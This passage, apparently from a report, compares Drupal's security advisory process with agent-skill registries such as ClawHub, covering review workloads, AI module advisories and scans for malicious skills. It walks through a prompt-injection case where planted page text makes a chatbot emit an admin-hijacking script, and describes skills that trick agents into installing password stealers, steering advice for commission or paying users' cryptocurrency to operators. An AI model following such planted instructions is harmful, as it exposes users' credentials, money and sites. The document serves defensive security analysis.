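Authors submit skills at weekends too, so that is 875 hours a week. A full-time reviewer who read carefully for six hours a day, five days a week, would contribute 30 hours, so the registry would need about 30 of them, even if none were ever ill or on holiday. It would need about 440 volunteers if each gave two hours a week.

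The result depends heavily on both assumptions. Someone might review a page of plain instructions in five minutes, while a skill with several scripts could take an hour. The table gives the hours of review needed per day.

| Submissions per day | 5 minutes each | 15 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 25 | 100 |
| 500 | 42 | 125 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 167 | 500 | 2,000 |

ClawHub was checking thousands of publications a day by June 2026, so the bottom row is closer to its situation. The table also assumes that only one person reads each skill, asks the author no questions and doesn't review it again after corrections.

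A registry with too little review time would quickly build up a backlog. With 50 hours of review a day at 15 minutes per skill, it could finish 200 of each day's 500 skills. The other 300 would wait, and after 30 days the backlog would be 9,000. An author who submitted a skill on day 30 would wait 45 days for an answer. Some authors would give up and publish elsewhere, as some Drupal authors did before 2017, and their users would then get neither the review nor the registry's warnings.

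Reviewing each author once, as Drupal does for the vetted role, would take far less time. One contributor accounted for 17,284 of the public skill files in the study of reusable skills. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take one full-time reviewer 4,321 hours, or nearly three years at the pace above. Reading one sample would take 15 minutes, but the reviewer would be trusting the author with more than 17,000 files that nobody at the registry had opened.

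Automated screening could reduce the work to what one reviewer can do in an ordinary day. If a scanner cleared 95% of the 500 daily submissions, people would have to read only 25, which takes a little over six hours. The safety of the other 475 would depend entirely on how often the scanner missed a problem.

The registry could also skip advance review and respond only to reports, as Drupal does for modules. Its workload would then depend on how many people were looking for flaws and how good their tools were. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills with a command-injection flaw in one scan of ClawHub. If they had reported all 315 to a team working at Drupal's record October pace of 106 advisories a month, the last fix would have come out about three months later. Drupal reached that pace with paid reviewers and two decades of practice, which a new registry would not have when someone first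 scanned its whole catalogue.

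## AI modules and agent skills inside Drupal's process

Drupal's security team already handles flaws in modules that connect websites to language models, and its usual procedure has worked for them. Drupal developers now distribute agent skills too, but it is much less clear how the procedure applies to skills. None of the AI module advisories described here involves an author who deliberately wrote harmful instructions, so they aren't evidence of how Drupal would handle such a case.

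### The AI module and the MCP module

The AI module connects a Drupal site to language models from various companies. Site owners can turn on submodules that add a chatbot, translate pages or search the site. Digital Matters' *Drupal AI Module Advisories* (2026) counts 27,603 sites using the module, about 4% of the sites that reported to Drupal.org in August.

The AI module has security advisory coverage. OSV's *DRUPAL-CONTRIB-2025-003* (2025) records an early advisory, from January 2025, about the module's chatbot. The flaw allowed cross-site request forgery, a web security problem that long predates AI chatbots. In this attack, an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request the user didn't intend.

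Coverage applies only to supported branches, and the AI module's maintainers drop branches quickly. On 2 September 2026 they fixed two flaws in the 1.3 branch. Eight weeks later they fixed eight more, but by then they had stopped supporting 1.3, so its users had to move to 1.4 or 1.5 to get the fixes.

The MCP module turns a Drupal site into a tool server. *About the Drupal AI Initiative* reports that the module's developers released version 1.2 in late 2025 and announced that it was "now security covered". The new version added login through OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. A site owner can choose where the tools come from, including Drush, Drupal's command-line tool. Security coverage would apply to a mistake in how the module checks a login, but it wouldn't protect a site owner who deliberately offered agents a Drush command that deletes users.

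### How planted text becomes a script

The advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (SA-CONTRIB-2026-119, 2026) concerns the AI Chatbot submodule. With some older agent setups, the submodule didn't properly clean the chatbot's structured results before showing them. Suppose a travel company uses such a setup, and a freelance editor wants to take over its site.

1. The editor adds a paragraph to a hotel's page telling any AI model that reads it to include a certain piece of HTML in its answer. The HTML contains a short script.
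2. An administrator asks the chatbot about the hotel, and the chatbot sends the page's text to the model.
3. The model treats the editor's paragraph as an instruction and puts the HTML in its answer.
4. AI Chatbot displays the answer without removing the script.
5. The administrator's browser runs the script, which can do what the administrator could do on the site, such as create an administrator account for the editor.

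The advisory places the fault at step 4 and mentions the need for a successful prompt injection only as something that makes the attack harder. Installing the fix therefore stops the script, but the model may still follow the instructions in the editor's paragraph and, for instance, tell the administrator that the hotel has excellent reviews.

The flaw scored 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 10 points, the bottom of the Moderately Critical band. The attacker needs administrator access, which on Drupal's scale includes broad permissions that Drupal doesn't mark as restricted. The scale has no metric for how reliably a model follows planted text. If someone found wording that worked on every model, the team might change the attack's complexity from Complex to Basic, which would add one point.

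In other modules, more people could exploit the same weakness. AI SEO/GEO Analyzer, which 3,012 sites use, sends a page and its comments to a model and turns the reply into a report for privileged users, so an attacker might only need to be able to post a comment. The module's mistake was to display the model's output as HTML without checking it. The DropTimes' *Drupal Advisories Flag Unsupported Projects, SQL Injection, and AI-Generated HTML* points out that the July advisory for this module didn't treat AI output as inherently unsafe.

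### The eight advisories of 28 October

Eight of the 39 module advisories that Drupal published on 28 October concerned the AI module. The table sorts them by whether an attack would need a language model. The last column is a judgement based on the conditions that Digital Matters lists and the weakness types in stack.watch's *Artificial Intelligence Drupal Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the module's CVE records.

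| Advisory | Flaw | Score | Does the attack need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-269 | Script in Markdown links | 15 | Probably |
| 2026-266 | Script in displayed HTML | 14 | Probably |
| 2026-273 | Script in AI Automators | 11 | Probably |
| 2026-268 | Links that send information to outside sites | 11 | Probably |
| 2026-272 | Script in HTMX attributes | 14 | Probably not |
| 2026-267 | Script in AI Chatbot, from someone who can manage page blocks | 13 | Probably not |
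| 2026-270 | Access bypass in AI Search when it caches results | 10 | No |
| 2026-271 | Speech recordings left in a temporary folder | 8 | No |

The Markdown flaw was the only one the team rated Critical. Models often write their answers in Markdown, a simple way of marking up text, and the site converts them to HTML. The AI module has a service that removes dangerous elements from this output, which other modules can also use, but it didn't check some links properly. An attacker didn't need to log in, and the attack worked on default settings.

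HTMX is a code library that uses special HTML attributes to load new content into a page. The table counts the AI module's HTMX flaw as an ordinary web error because, a week later, Drupal published advisories for HTMX flaws in htmLawed and Extended HTML Filter, which clean up HTML and have nothing to do with AI. The recordings are a simpler case, since anyone who could read the temporary folder could listen to them.

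Even when an attack needs a model, developers can fix the flaw with ordinary code. They can remove scripts from the model's output or block links to unknown sites, whatever the model writes. This is why Drupal's process works well for these flaws. Installing version 1.5.2 or 1.4.11 fixed all eight.

The process has been less effective at preventing similar mistakes. In March, an advisory also titled *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) warned that previewing HTML written by a model could expose secrets from the request. For example, the HTML might include an image whose web address contains the secret, and the browser would send that secret to the attacker's server when loading the image. OSV's *DRUPAL-CONTRIB-2026-054* (2026) records a June advisory for the same preview feature, this time including cross-site scripting. Eight of the 14 flaws that stack.watch counts for 2026 are cross-site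 scripting. Drupal asks maintainers to look for similar mistakes when they fix one, but here they either missed some or added new ones later.

Site owners who rely on CVE records can also learn of a flaw late. The team announced the chatbot flaw on 2 September, but stack.watch dates its CVE record 22 October, 50 days later. For the October batch, the gap was only two days. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, imports machine-readable files that Drupal's team publishes, and it had the June advisory the same day. A skill registry could publish such files too, so host applications wouldn't have to wait for a CVE record.

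### Agents that can see too much

Some advisories concern what an agent can access rather than what it writes. In June, *AI Agents* (2026) described a flaw in a module that gives agents tools for working on a site. The module didn't properly check permissions when a tool loaded content, so someone allowed to talk to the agent could ask it for pages they couldn't open themselves. The AI module had a related flaw that month: some of Drupal's built-in actions didn't properly check access when an agent used them as tools.

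The September advisory for AI Translate, also titled *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), followed the same pattern. A user could have the submodule translate a page that included fields or linked items with stricter access rules than the page itself.

These are examples of the confused deputy problem, and developers can fix them by checking the permissions of the person who made the request. But the check would still pass if an administrator's agent followed a stranger's planted instructions to open a confidential page.

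### How skills reach a Drupal project

Drupal's agent skills mostly help coding agents build and maintain sites. In *Proposal*, fago suggested that each module include its skills in a folder, so that the instructions change with the code. A skill delivered this way would have a version number, a known maintainer and a private channel for reporting flaws, none of which the common skill format requires.

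Angie Byron, a long-standing Drupal contributor who posts as webchick, found Drupal's skills and tool servers so scattered that she proposed writing a guide to finding them. She also helps lead AI Best Practices, a project that aims to give developers one sensible starting set. According to Packagist's *drupal / ai_best_practices*, a developer allows Composer to run the project's plugin and then installs it. The plugin finds skills, copies them into the folder where coding agents look for them, and writes AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents.

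By default, the plugin takes every skill it finds in the project, its Drupal modules and its other Composer packages. If two skills have the same name, the project's own has priority. Developers can exclude particular skills, but they have to know about them first. In an issue that webchick opened, a tester called zorz reported that the plugin had copied in a test-writing skill from the AI module. zorz's only complaint was that AGENTS.md didn't mention the new skill. Ronald te Brake, who wrote the synchronisation code, replied that most agents would find it in the folder anyway.

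A developer who installs a module for its features can therefore also get instructions for their agent. Those instructions could come from a library the module depends on, and Drupal's coverage excludes such libraries. The plugin checks each skill against the format specification, but a correctly formatted skill that told agents to upload passwords could pass. By comparison, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI prompts users to confirm when they install a skill from a remote source and again when the agent activates it, according to The DropTimes' *Agent Skills Share a Format but Not a Distribution Model*.

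Copied skills are also harder to withdraw than modules. The project advises teams to save the skills folder with their code, so colleagues who never ran the plugin get the skills too. Removing the plugin leaves the copies in place. The plugin synchronises skills automatically only when Composer installs or updates AI Best Practices, so a developer who updates just the AI module may keep an old copy of its skill until they run the synchronisation command. Even if everyone installed a corrected module after a Drupal advisory, their agents could keep reading the old instructions.

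In early November 2026, AI Best Practices had only development versions and no stable release, so Drupal's rules excluded the project itself from coverage. The test-writing skill that zorz found is in a different position because the AI module has covered releases.

### The dispute over where skills belong

Drupal's developers have not agreed on how to store and deliver skills. One proposal is for modules to keep them in a folder called `.ai/skills`. Byron asked whether every project should use `skills` instead, and te Brake saw value in that. A module's skill might also have the same name as one from elsewhere. Under the proposal, this would trigger a warning instead of one silently replacing the other.

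The developer trebormc questioned whether Composer should install skills. trebormc thought they belonged with each developer's own setup, because a skill for clearing a site's cache may need different commands depending on how the developer runs the site, and coding agents don't all use the same tool names. Te Brake agreed that the question might have to be settled before a proper release, but wanted people to have something to test in the meantime.

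The developers are also considering dropping their own synchronisation tool and relying more on skills.sh. They already publish the project's skills in a catalogue that general-purpose installers can read, and describe the Composer method as supported "until skill sync is retired".

The choice affects security. If skills arrive inside modules, Drupal can name the affected version in an advisory, and the site's update warnings will reach its administrators. Drupal has no record of who has a skill if developers install it directly from an outside repository. However, developers would be less likely to get a skill by accident with a separate installer, because they would have to choose their skills.

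### Harmful wording in a skill file

It is unclear whether Drupal would treat harmful wording in a skill as a security flaw and publish an advisory. The developers' discussion of the synchronisation code covered folders, commands and testing, but not this question.

Suppose a skill in a covered module tells coding agents to open a restricted page to all visitors while testing it. The author forgot to tell agents to restore the restriction afterwards, so some of them leave private pages open. An advisory has a good case behind it, because Drupal.org hosts the skill in a stable release and the maintainer can correct it. But the module's code works as intended, and the harm depends on which model a developer uses. An ordinary advisory would also be incomplete, since installing the corrected skill wouldn't close pages that agents already left open.

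A hostile skill would be even harder to handle. Suppose its author told agents to send the site's database password to an outside address and called this a routine backup. Drupal's experience with the AI module offers little help, because in those cases the maintainers could make the software treat a model's output as untrusted and filter it. The same kind of filter wouldn't work on a skill, which consists of instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. The security team would face the same problem as with the planted version of expense-filer.

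## Attacks and emergencies in both ecosystems

Drupal's worst emergencies began when it announced a fix for a programmer's honest mistake. Attackers learned of the flaw from the announcement and reached sites before the owners updated. In the documented attacks on agent extensions, the authors made the extensions harmful on purpose, and users were in danger as soon as they installed them. Announcing a flaw early would have helped attackers in the Drupal cases but protected users in the agent cases.

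### The seven-hour warning of 2014

On 15 October 2014, Drupal released version 7.32 to fix an SQL injection flaw in its core. Any visitor could use the flaw to run commands on a site's database without logging in. Every earlier release of Drupal 7, going back to January 2011, had it. Sektion Eins, a German security firm, found the flaw while auditing Drupal for a client and told Drupal's security team in the third week of September.

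The team debated releasing the fix early. Its main concern, according to a question-and-answer page from Drupal (2014), was when site owners would have time to update. Many of them were preparing for a conference in Amsterdam that began on 29 September, and would spend the week after it catching up on other work. The team therefore waited for its regular release date. The flaw seems to have stayed secret until then, since Drupal described attacks only from after the release.

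Automated attacks began within hours. Two weeks later, Drupal (2014) told site owners to assume that attackers had compromised every Drupal 7 site not patched by 23:00 UTC on 15 October, seven hours after the announcement. In India, that window ran from 9:30 in the evening to 4:30 in the morning. In its original advisory, Drupal (2014) had scored the flaw 20 out of 25, and the team raised the score to 25 once exploits appeared.

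Updating closed the hole but did not remove anything an attacker had left behind. Some attackers patched the sites they broke into, to keep rivals out. One administrator, steve962, found that a site had been patched, though nobody on the team had done it, and that an unfamiliar file had been created one second before the patch. Other developers worked out that the file would let the intruder run any PHP code later. Volunteers wrote tools to search for known traces of break-ins, but xurizaemon, who wrote one of them, cautioned that such a tool could detect a break-in but not rule one out.

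Drupal advised site owners who hadn't patched in time to take the site offline, restore a backup from before 15 October and redo later changes by hand. Someone who has run a malicious skill is in a similar position, because deleting the skill doesn't undo what it did. A backup can restore damaged files, but stolen passwords remain exposed.

File permissions gave some sites a second layer of protection. likewhoa, who had not updated every site in time, reported that attackers failed to plant a file because the web server could not write to Drupal's code folders. This did not protect the database, but it blocked one common way for attackers to keep access. Limits on what an agent can write to could similarly reduce the damage from a bad skill, even if the registry's operators noticed it too late.

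### A flaw in a module that was switched off

Coder is a module that checks whether developers' code follows Drupal's standards. In July 2016, Drupal (2016) announced that an anonymous visitor could run PHP code on a site by sending a request straight to one of Coder's script files. The attack worked even if Coder wasn't turned on, as long as its files were on the server and reachable from the web.

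An owner who checked only the list of active modules would have thought the site was safe. Developers use Coder while building a site, and anyone who copied the whole project to the public server copied the flaw too. Drupal told owners to delete the module's folder from public sites or install a fixed version. The module's maintainer, Jim Berry, prepared the fix with a member of the security team, which is how Drupal's process is supposed to work. The advisory gave the flaw 20 points and listed exploitation as theoretical.

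Switching off an agent skill may leave its scripts on the disk in the same way. Another skill or a prompt injection could then tell the agent to run one of them. A withdrawal notice should therefore tell users to delete the files, and a host application that checks for withdrawn skills should search the folders as well as the list of active skills.

### The PostgreSQL flaw of May 2026

The flaw that Drupal fixed on 20 May 2026 was also an SQL injection open to anonymous visitors, but it affected only sites using PostgreSQL, one of several databases that Drupal supports. Michael Maturi reported it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082* (2026) explains that Drupal built part of a database command from the labels attached to values in a visitor's request, so an attacker could put commands in the labels. The fix replaced the labels with plain numbers. Drupal's 2014 patch had corrected the same kind of mistake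 in another part of the database code.

The security team gave two days' notice of the release. It withheld the details but told site owners to reserve time on the Wednesday and to update to the latest release in their branch beforehand, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Schedules Highly Critical Core Security Release for 20 May* (2026). It also prepared fixes for versions it no longer supported, including patches for Drupal 8 and 9 that it had not thoroughly tested and that owners had to apply by hand. Drupal Steward, a firewall service, immediately protected the sites that used it against the known forms of the attack.

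The Drupal Security Team scored the flaw at 20 points (4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 1). The last two metrics were low because nobody had published an exploit and few sites were open to attack. Within hours of the release, people were sharing the code change on social media, and someone had published a test for the flaw. On 22 May, Drupal raised the score because attackers were trying to exploit the flaw. Under Drupal's formula, changing the exploit metric from Theoretical to Exploit would bring the total to 23. The US government's cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies until 27 May to secure their sites.

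Counts of attempted attacks differ widely. F5 (2026), a company that runs decoy servers to observe attackers, saw no attempts before the announcement. It recorded the first ones on 22 May and 576 by the end of the month. TheDropTimes' *CISA Warns of Active Exploitation of Drupal Vulnerability CVE-2026-9082* (2026) reports that Imperva, another security company, counted more than 15,000 attempts on nearly 6,000 sites. The article dates Imperva's report to 21 May, the day before F5 saw its first attempt. F5 could see only attacks on its own decoys, so attackers may have started earlier elsewhere. Neither figure shows how many break-ins succeeded.

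Site owners had more time than in 2014, perhaps a day or two instead of a few hours. The advance notice may have helped them use that time, but it probably didn't slow the attackers. They had less to gain from hurrying because the flaw affected far fewer sites.

Attackers may be quicker next time. TheDropTimes' *Miggo Reports 51-Minute AI Exploit Test for Drupal CVE-2026-9082* describes how researchers at the security vendor Miggo waited for the release, found the relevant change and used Claude to build a working exploit in 51 minutes for less than $10. Miggo has a commercial interest in the conclusion of its report, *The Death of Patch-First*, but others could easily afford to try the same exercise. Attackers can also use the advance notice that helps site owners plan for a release.

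Drupal has since given the same kind of notice for a module. Its *Upcoming critical contributed project security release on September 23, 2026* (2026) warned that a widely used module would receive a large number of advisories two days later.

Secrecy before a release can also fail. In October 2026, the Drupal Association audited Drupal.org after installing fixes for a security problem called PHP2Shell. The earliest attack attempt reported by Amazon came four days before the public disclosure, according to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Association Audits Drupal.org After PHP2Shell Fixes* (2026). Attackers could therefore have broken into a server even if its owner installed the fix within minutes.

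### Has anyone published a malicious module on Drupal.org?

There seems to be no public record of a malicious module on Drupal.org, or of an attacker taking over a legitimate one. However, in 2013 intruders used a flaw in third-party software to put malicious files on Drupal.org's servers. Softpedia reported at the time that there was no evidence they had altered Drupal's core or any contributed project.

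Attackers have also distributed harmful Drupal code outside Drupal.org. Fox-IT's *CryptoPHP* (2014) describes a backdoor, a hidden way into a site, in thousands of plugins and themes for WordPress, Joomla and Drupal. SecurityWeek's *Malicious CMS Plugins Used to Hijack Web Servers For Black Hat SEO* reports that researchers found the Drupal version only in themes, which control a site's appearance. The attackers spread the backdoor through pirated copies of paid products on other websites. Modules on Drupal.org are free, so site owners have little reason to look for pirated ones.

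In June 2024, some legitimate modules exposed sites to malicious code from polyfill.io, an outside service that supplied scripts to help older browsers display web pages. The service had begun sending the code to visitors after a new owner took it over. Drupal's *3rd Party Libraries and Supply Chains* (2024) confirmed that this affected some contributed projects. Acquia, a company that hosts Drupal sites, named Webform as one that might be affected and told customers to search their code for the service's address. Checking each release would not have caught the problem, because the modules' own files had not changed. The same would be true of a plugin whose remote tool server turned malicious.

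Attackers who obtained developers' reused passwords put malware into five plugins in the official directory of WordPress, a larger rival of Drupal, according to Wordfence's *Developer Accounts Compromised Due to Credential Reuse in WordPress.org Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The malware created administrator accounts and stole data. Drupal seems to have avoided this kind of attack, but its maintainers can reuse passwords too, and a vetted maintainer's stolen account would keep its permissions.

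Drupal's clean record could mean that its community is careful, that attackers prefer bigger targets or that nobody has noticed an attack. An attack can go unnoticed for years. *Popular WordPress redirect plugin found with years-old backdoor* (Constantinescu, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which the founder of a hosting company traced security alerts on a dozen customers' sites to a plugin with more than 70,000 active installations. The backdoor came from versions distributed years earlier. A backdoor in a Drupal module with 50 users might never set off an alert.

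Drupal's public notices could also obscure the fact that a module was malicious. If the team found a planted backdoor and used its standard notice, the archive would list the module as unsupported, just like any other unsupported module.

Code can also look malicious when its purpose is legitimate. Drupal's QA Accounts module lets people log in with a well-known username and password, which is convenient on a test site behind a firewall. On a public site it would work much like a backdoor, although its maintainers are open about what it does. In July 2026, Drupal (2026) announced that the maintainers had chosen to give up the module's security coverage.

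### The first wave on ClawHub

Malicious skills appeared on ClawHub within weeks of its opening. In early February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the registry and found 341 malicious ones (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*). Koi traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. If so, the 341 skills came from at most seven separate operations.

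The attackers disguised their skills as tools people were likely to want, such as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube tools and Google Workspace connections. Some had names close to those of legitimate skills. The documentation included instructions to install a "prerequisite" before using any features. This downloaded a password-stealing program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. The program takes browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys. If the computer runs an agent, these can include every key the user has given it.

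The user, or an agent acting for the user, had to carry out the harmful step, so a scanner that checked only the skill's files for malware might have found nothing. The other six skills worked differently. Some hid a remote-access backdoor in otherwise functional code, so the attack began during normal use.

Koi later raised its count to 824, when ClawHub listed more than 10,000 skills. Another security company, Antiy, counted 1,184 over the registry's whole history, including skills that ClawHub had already removed. These totals cover different sets of skills, so they don't show how fast the attacks grew. Between Koi's two counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the registry fell from 12% to about 8%.

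### Skills that passed the scanners

ClawHub responded with the automated scanning described earlier. Unit 42 (2026) then found five malicious skills, which show three ways in which their authors adapted to the scanning or didn't need to.

Two skills published in May claimed to help users of a financial charting service. They reused the false prerequisite from the February campaign with a different password stealer and a new server. More than 300 skills in the first wave had followed the same pattern, yet one of the new skills had a "Pass" from ClawHub's audit and the other had no verdict. The attackers had done little to disguise the skills beyond putting the harmful program on another website, so that each skill contained only directions to it.

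The author of a third skill had prepared its harmful file so that many scanners would skip it. Researchers at the security company JFrog publicly described the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. The scanner's mistake explains how the skill got in, but leaving it available after March was a failure to follow up on public information, which better scanning would not fix.

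The last two skills contained no conventional malware. A financial adviser called money-radar instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products before answering any question, and to recommend them through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other skill, letssendit, had agents pay their users' cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet to launch a new token, which the operator would buy cheaply before giving any to the agents. Both skills used the agent's normal ability to give advice or make payments, but to benefit the people behind the skills at the users' expense.

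### postmark-mcp

In September 2025, Koi reported an attack on users of postmark-mcp, a tool server distributed on npm. The package let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service that was not involved in it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly sent a copy of every email to an address belonging to the package's author.

A careful reader of any earlier version would have found nothing wrong. The new line was also an ordinary use of email, since many legitimate programs send hidden copies. It was harmful because users hadn't asked for the copies, which went to a stranger.

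When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, the developer did not reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep sending out the users' email. This is only one case, but an author with something to hide might be expected to react the same way to the private email that begins Drupal's process.

### Comparing the cases

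The table compares the six incidents, counting the five skills from Unit 42 as one.

| Incident | Who caused the harm | Who found it | How long users were at risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in Drupal, 2014 | Outsiders who exploited an honest mistake | A firm auditing Drupal for a client | Mass attacks began within hours of the fix | Update; restore a backup if late |
| Coder, 2016 | No attacks known when announced | Someone who reported it to the security team | Until owners deleted or updated the files | Delete or update |
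| PostgreSQL flaw, May 2026 | Outsiders who exploited an honest mistake | An individual who reported it privately | Attacks began within about two days of the fix | Update or apply a patch |
| First ClawHub campaign, 2026 | The skills' authors | A security company's audit | From installation, probably for days or weeks | Delete the skill, clean the computer, change passwords |
| Five later ClawHub skills, 2026 | The skills' authors | A security company's search | From installation; one stayed up for about two months after exposure | The same, and check for lost money |
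| postmark-mcp, 2025 | The package's author | A security company | From the first harmful version until users removed it | Remove the package, change any passwords sent by email |

In all three Drupal cases, a new version fixed the problem for site owners who installed it in time. In the agent cases, there was no trustworthy new version to install, because the attacker was the only person who could normally publish one.

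### What Drupal's rules would have done

Drupal's rules would not have stopped the February campaign at the outset, because the attackers could have published skills without applying for the vetted role. Each skill would have carried a warning that it had no security coverage. The warning might have put off some users, but almost every legitimate skill on a new registry would carry it too.

None of the 335 skills would have had coverage, so the security team could also have removed them all without having to notify their existing users. A registry that copied Drupal would need to announce malicious extensions whether or not their authors had opted in to coverage.

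Even a report might not have stopped the two charting skills, because the duty member checks that Drupal.org hosts the faulty code, and the stolen passwords went to a program on someone else's server. A sensible team member would probably decide that the skills' instructions were the problem, but the rule was not written with instructions in mind.

Drupal's procedure would have helped most with the skill that JFrog exposed in March. If ClawHub had treated JFrog's publication as a report, applied Drupal's two-week limit and received no reply, it could have withdrawn the skill by mid-April, a month before Unit 42 found it still available. A shorter limit would be better when the evidence points to malware.

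No Drupal rule fits money-radar or letssendit well. Both worked as written, so an advisory process designed to find mistakes would have given their authors nothing to fix. The Drupal Association's terms of service ban malicious material, which might cover a scheme to take users' money. Biased advice is harder to classify, because many legitimate websites earn commission on what they recommend.

Drupal's review of maintainers would have given false reassurance about postmark-mcp, because the author could have submitted one of the clean versions as the code sample. The ten-day wait for coverage would only have delayed the shield. ClawHub's rule of scanning every version is better suited to catching this attack, though a scanner would have to recognise one unwanted email address in working code.

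Drupal keeps unsupported projects online, which would have been useful afterwards. When an author deletes a package, the page where its users would look for an explanation disappears too.

Users can also protect themselves from some bad updates by pinning the version they install. In May 2026, an attacker pointed the version labels of four Composer packages for the PHP framework Laravel to malicious code. Projects that kept installing from a lockfile, a record of the exact code they had used before, stayed safe, according to TheDropTimes' *StepSecurity Says It Tracked 56 Open-Source Supply-Chain Compromises in 12 Months* (2026). A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would also have been safe, but someone who first installed it a week later would not.

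### Incidents that security vendors choose to publish

Almost everything known about the agent attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. In its report on the five skills, Unit 42 recommends several Palo Alto Networks products, including one from Koi. Unit 42 and Koi, the two main sources on malicious skills, therefore share a commercial interest.

Others can check the incidents themselves, because Unit 42 published fingerprints of the files. But the five cases don't show how often the scanners fail, because Unit 42 set out to describe skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Estimating the failure rate would also require knowing how many malicious skills the scanners stopped.

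Vendors also decide what counts as an incident. StepSecurity, which sells tools for securing software development, tracked six compromises between August 2025 and January 2026 and 50 between February and August. The increase could reflect more attacks, closer monitoring or both. The company counts only compromises of packages and tools that people already trusted, and leaves out those that were malicious from the start. That definition would exclude the entire ClawHavoc campaign. TheDropTimes found no evidence that any of the 56 compromises involved Drupal, but the list would also have excluded a new malicious module on Drupal.org.

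A striking attack also gets more attention than an ordinary mistake. A security company gains little by announcing that a weather skill doesn't check a city name, whereas Drupal publishes advisories for such flaws even if nobody has exploited them. Drupal's public record therefore consists almost entirely of honest mistakes and ClawHub's almost entirely of attacks, which exaggerates the difference between the two ecosystems. ClawHub has many honest mistakes too. Li and colleagues confirmed a command-injection flaw in 315 skills, nearly as many as Koi identified as malicious in its first audit.

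## What scans of skill registries found

Automated scans flag a quarter or more of all agent skills, but researchers who check the flags usually confirm malicious intent in fewer than 2% of skills. On ClawHub, 0.65% of skills had a confirmed mistake that could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Drupal's advisory process suits such mistakes. But when researchers attacked a live agent, most of the successful attacks ran in the agent's own shell, and fixing the skill would not have stopped them.

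### A quarter of skills raise an alarm

In December 2025, about two months after skills first appeared in Claude Code, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two catalogues that index public GitHub repositories. Removing duplicates, non-English skills and nearly empty ones left 31,132.

The study's detector, SkillScan, used pattern rules and text filters to look for 14 warning signs, such as code that downloads a script and runs it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of the 12,847 skills the rules or filters had picked out and judged whether the warning was justified. It upheld the warnings for 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of the full sample. To test the detector, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. SkillScan was right about 86.7% of the skills it flagged, and it found 82.5% of those the researchers considered vulnerable.

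The team counted malicious code, careless code and practices that might cause problems later as "vulnerable". Almost half of the flagged skills, 3,985, had only low-severity signs, such as not pinning a library to a specific version. That is poor practice, but not a specific flaw that a security team could describe in an advisory. Security-testing skills were also flagged often, because security testing includes reading password files.

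Liu, Wang and colleagues advise reading their figure as "patterns warranting review". They looked closely at the 87 riskiest skills and found clear signs of malice in 23, or 0.07% of the whole sample. The true share was probably higher, since they did not check the other flagged skills this way. Also, 17.3% of the skills they originally collected had already disappeared from GitHub, perhaps because someone noticed they were harmful.

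### Confirmed malicious skills

For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team collected 98,380 skills from the same two catalogues in January 2026. The researchers used pattern rules and GPT-5.2 to pick out 4,287 candidates, then ran each one in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys and watched it for up to 60 seconds. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed all 762 separately and counted a skill as malicious only if both thought it was. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection, and the catalogues' operators removed them all.

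This rate is a minimum. The team rechecked 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed because they needed several sessions to unfold. If the same share holds for all the rejected candidates, the test missed about 78 attacks, which would raise the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds. What those would have done is unclear, so the real rate could be much higher.

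Of the 632 separate problems in the malicious skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in program code, so a code review like Drupal's would have missed most of them.

Two publishers were responsible for most of the malicious skills found in a large scan of ClawHub. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 66,157 skills collected on 20 April 2026. Its tool translates written instructions into simple program steps so that it can trace data through the instructions and the scripts together. The tool flagged 2,473 candidates. After running these and reviewing the evidence by hand, the team confirmed 627 as malicious, or 0.95% of the skills scanned. The two publishers accounted for 552 of them. Without those 552 skills, the rate would have been 0.11% (75 of 65,605).

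By 15 July, nothing from the two publishers remained in the registry, and the team could still find only 23 of the 627. *MalSkillBench* (2026) similarly reports that two accounts published 81% of the 703 malicious skills its researchers gathered from real registries. The measured rate of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on whether one or two prolific attackers were active that month and whether the registry had already removed their skills. A single campaign likewise seems to account for nearly all of the 12% that Koi found in February.

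Attackers also reuse the same tricks. In *MalSkillBench*'s collection, 86.3% of the skills used the fake-prerequisite trick from that campaign. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 82 skills that hid an attack behind a harmless purpose. The largest group, 34 skills, carried out the attack through an installation step. A registry could catch many of these skills by checking for known tricks, though attackers would then have a reason to change their methods.

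### Snyk's scan

Snyk (2026), a company that sells security tools, scanned 3,984 skills in early February using language models and fixed rules. It found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%) and a problem of any severity in 1,467 (36.8%). Its staff confirmed that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious.

The "1467 Malicious Payloads" in Snyk's headline is the number of skills with any problem, 19 times the number its staff confirmed as malicious. The post also warns that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true only if people picked skills at random. Snyk found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, so the risk for someone who installs popular skills is probably lower, although attackers can inflate download counts.

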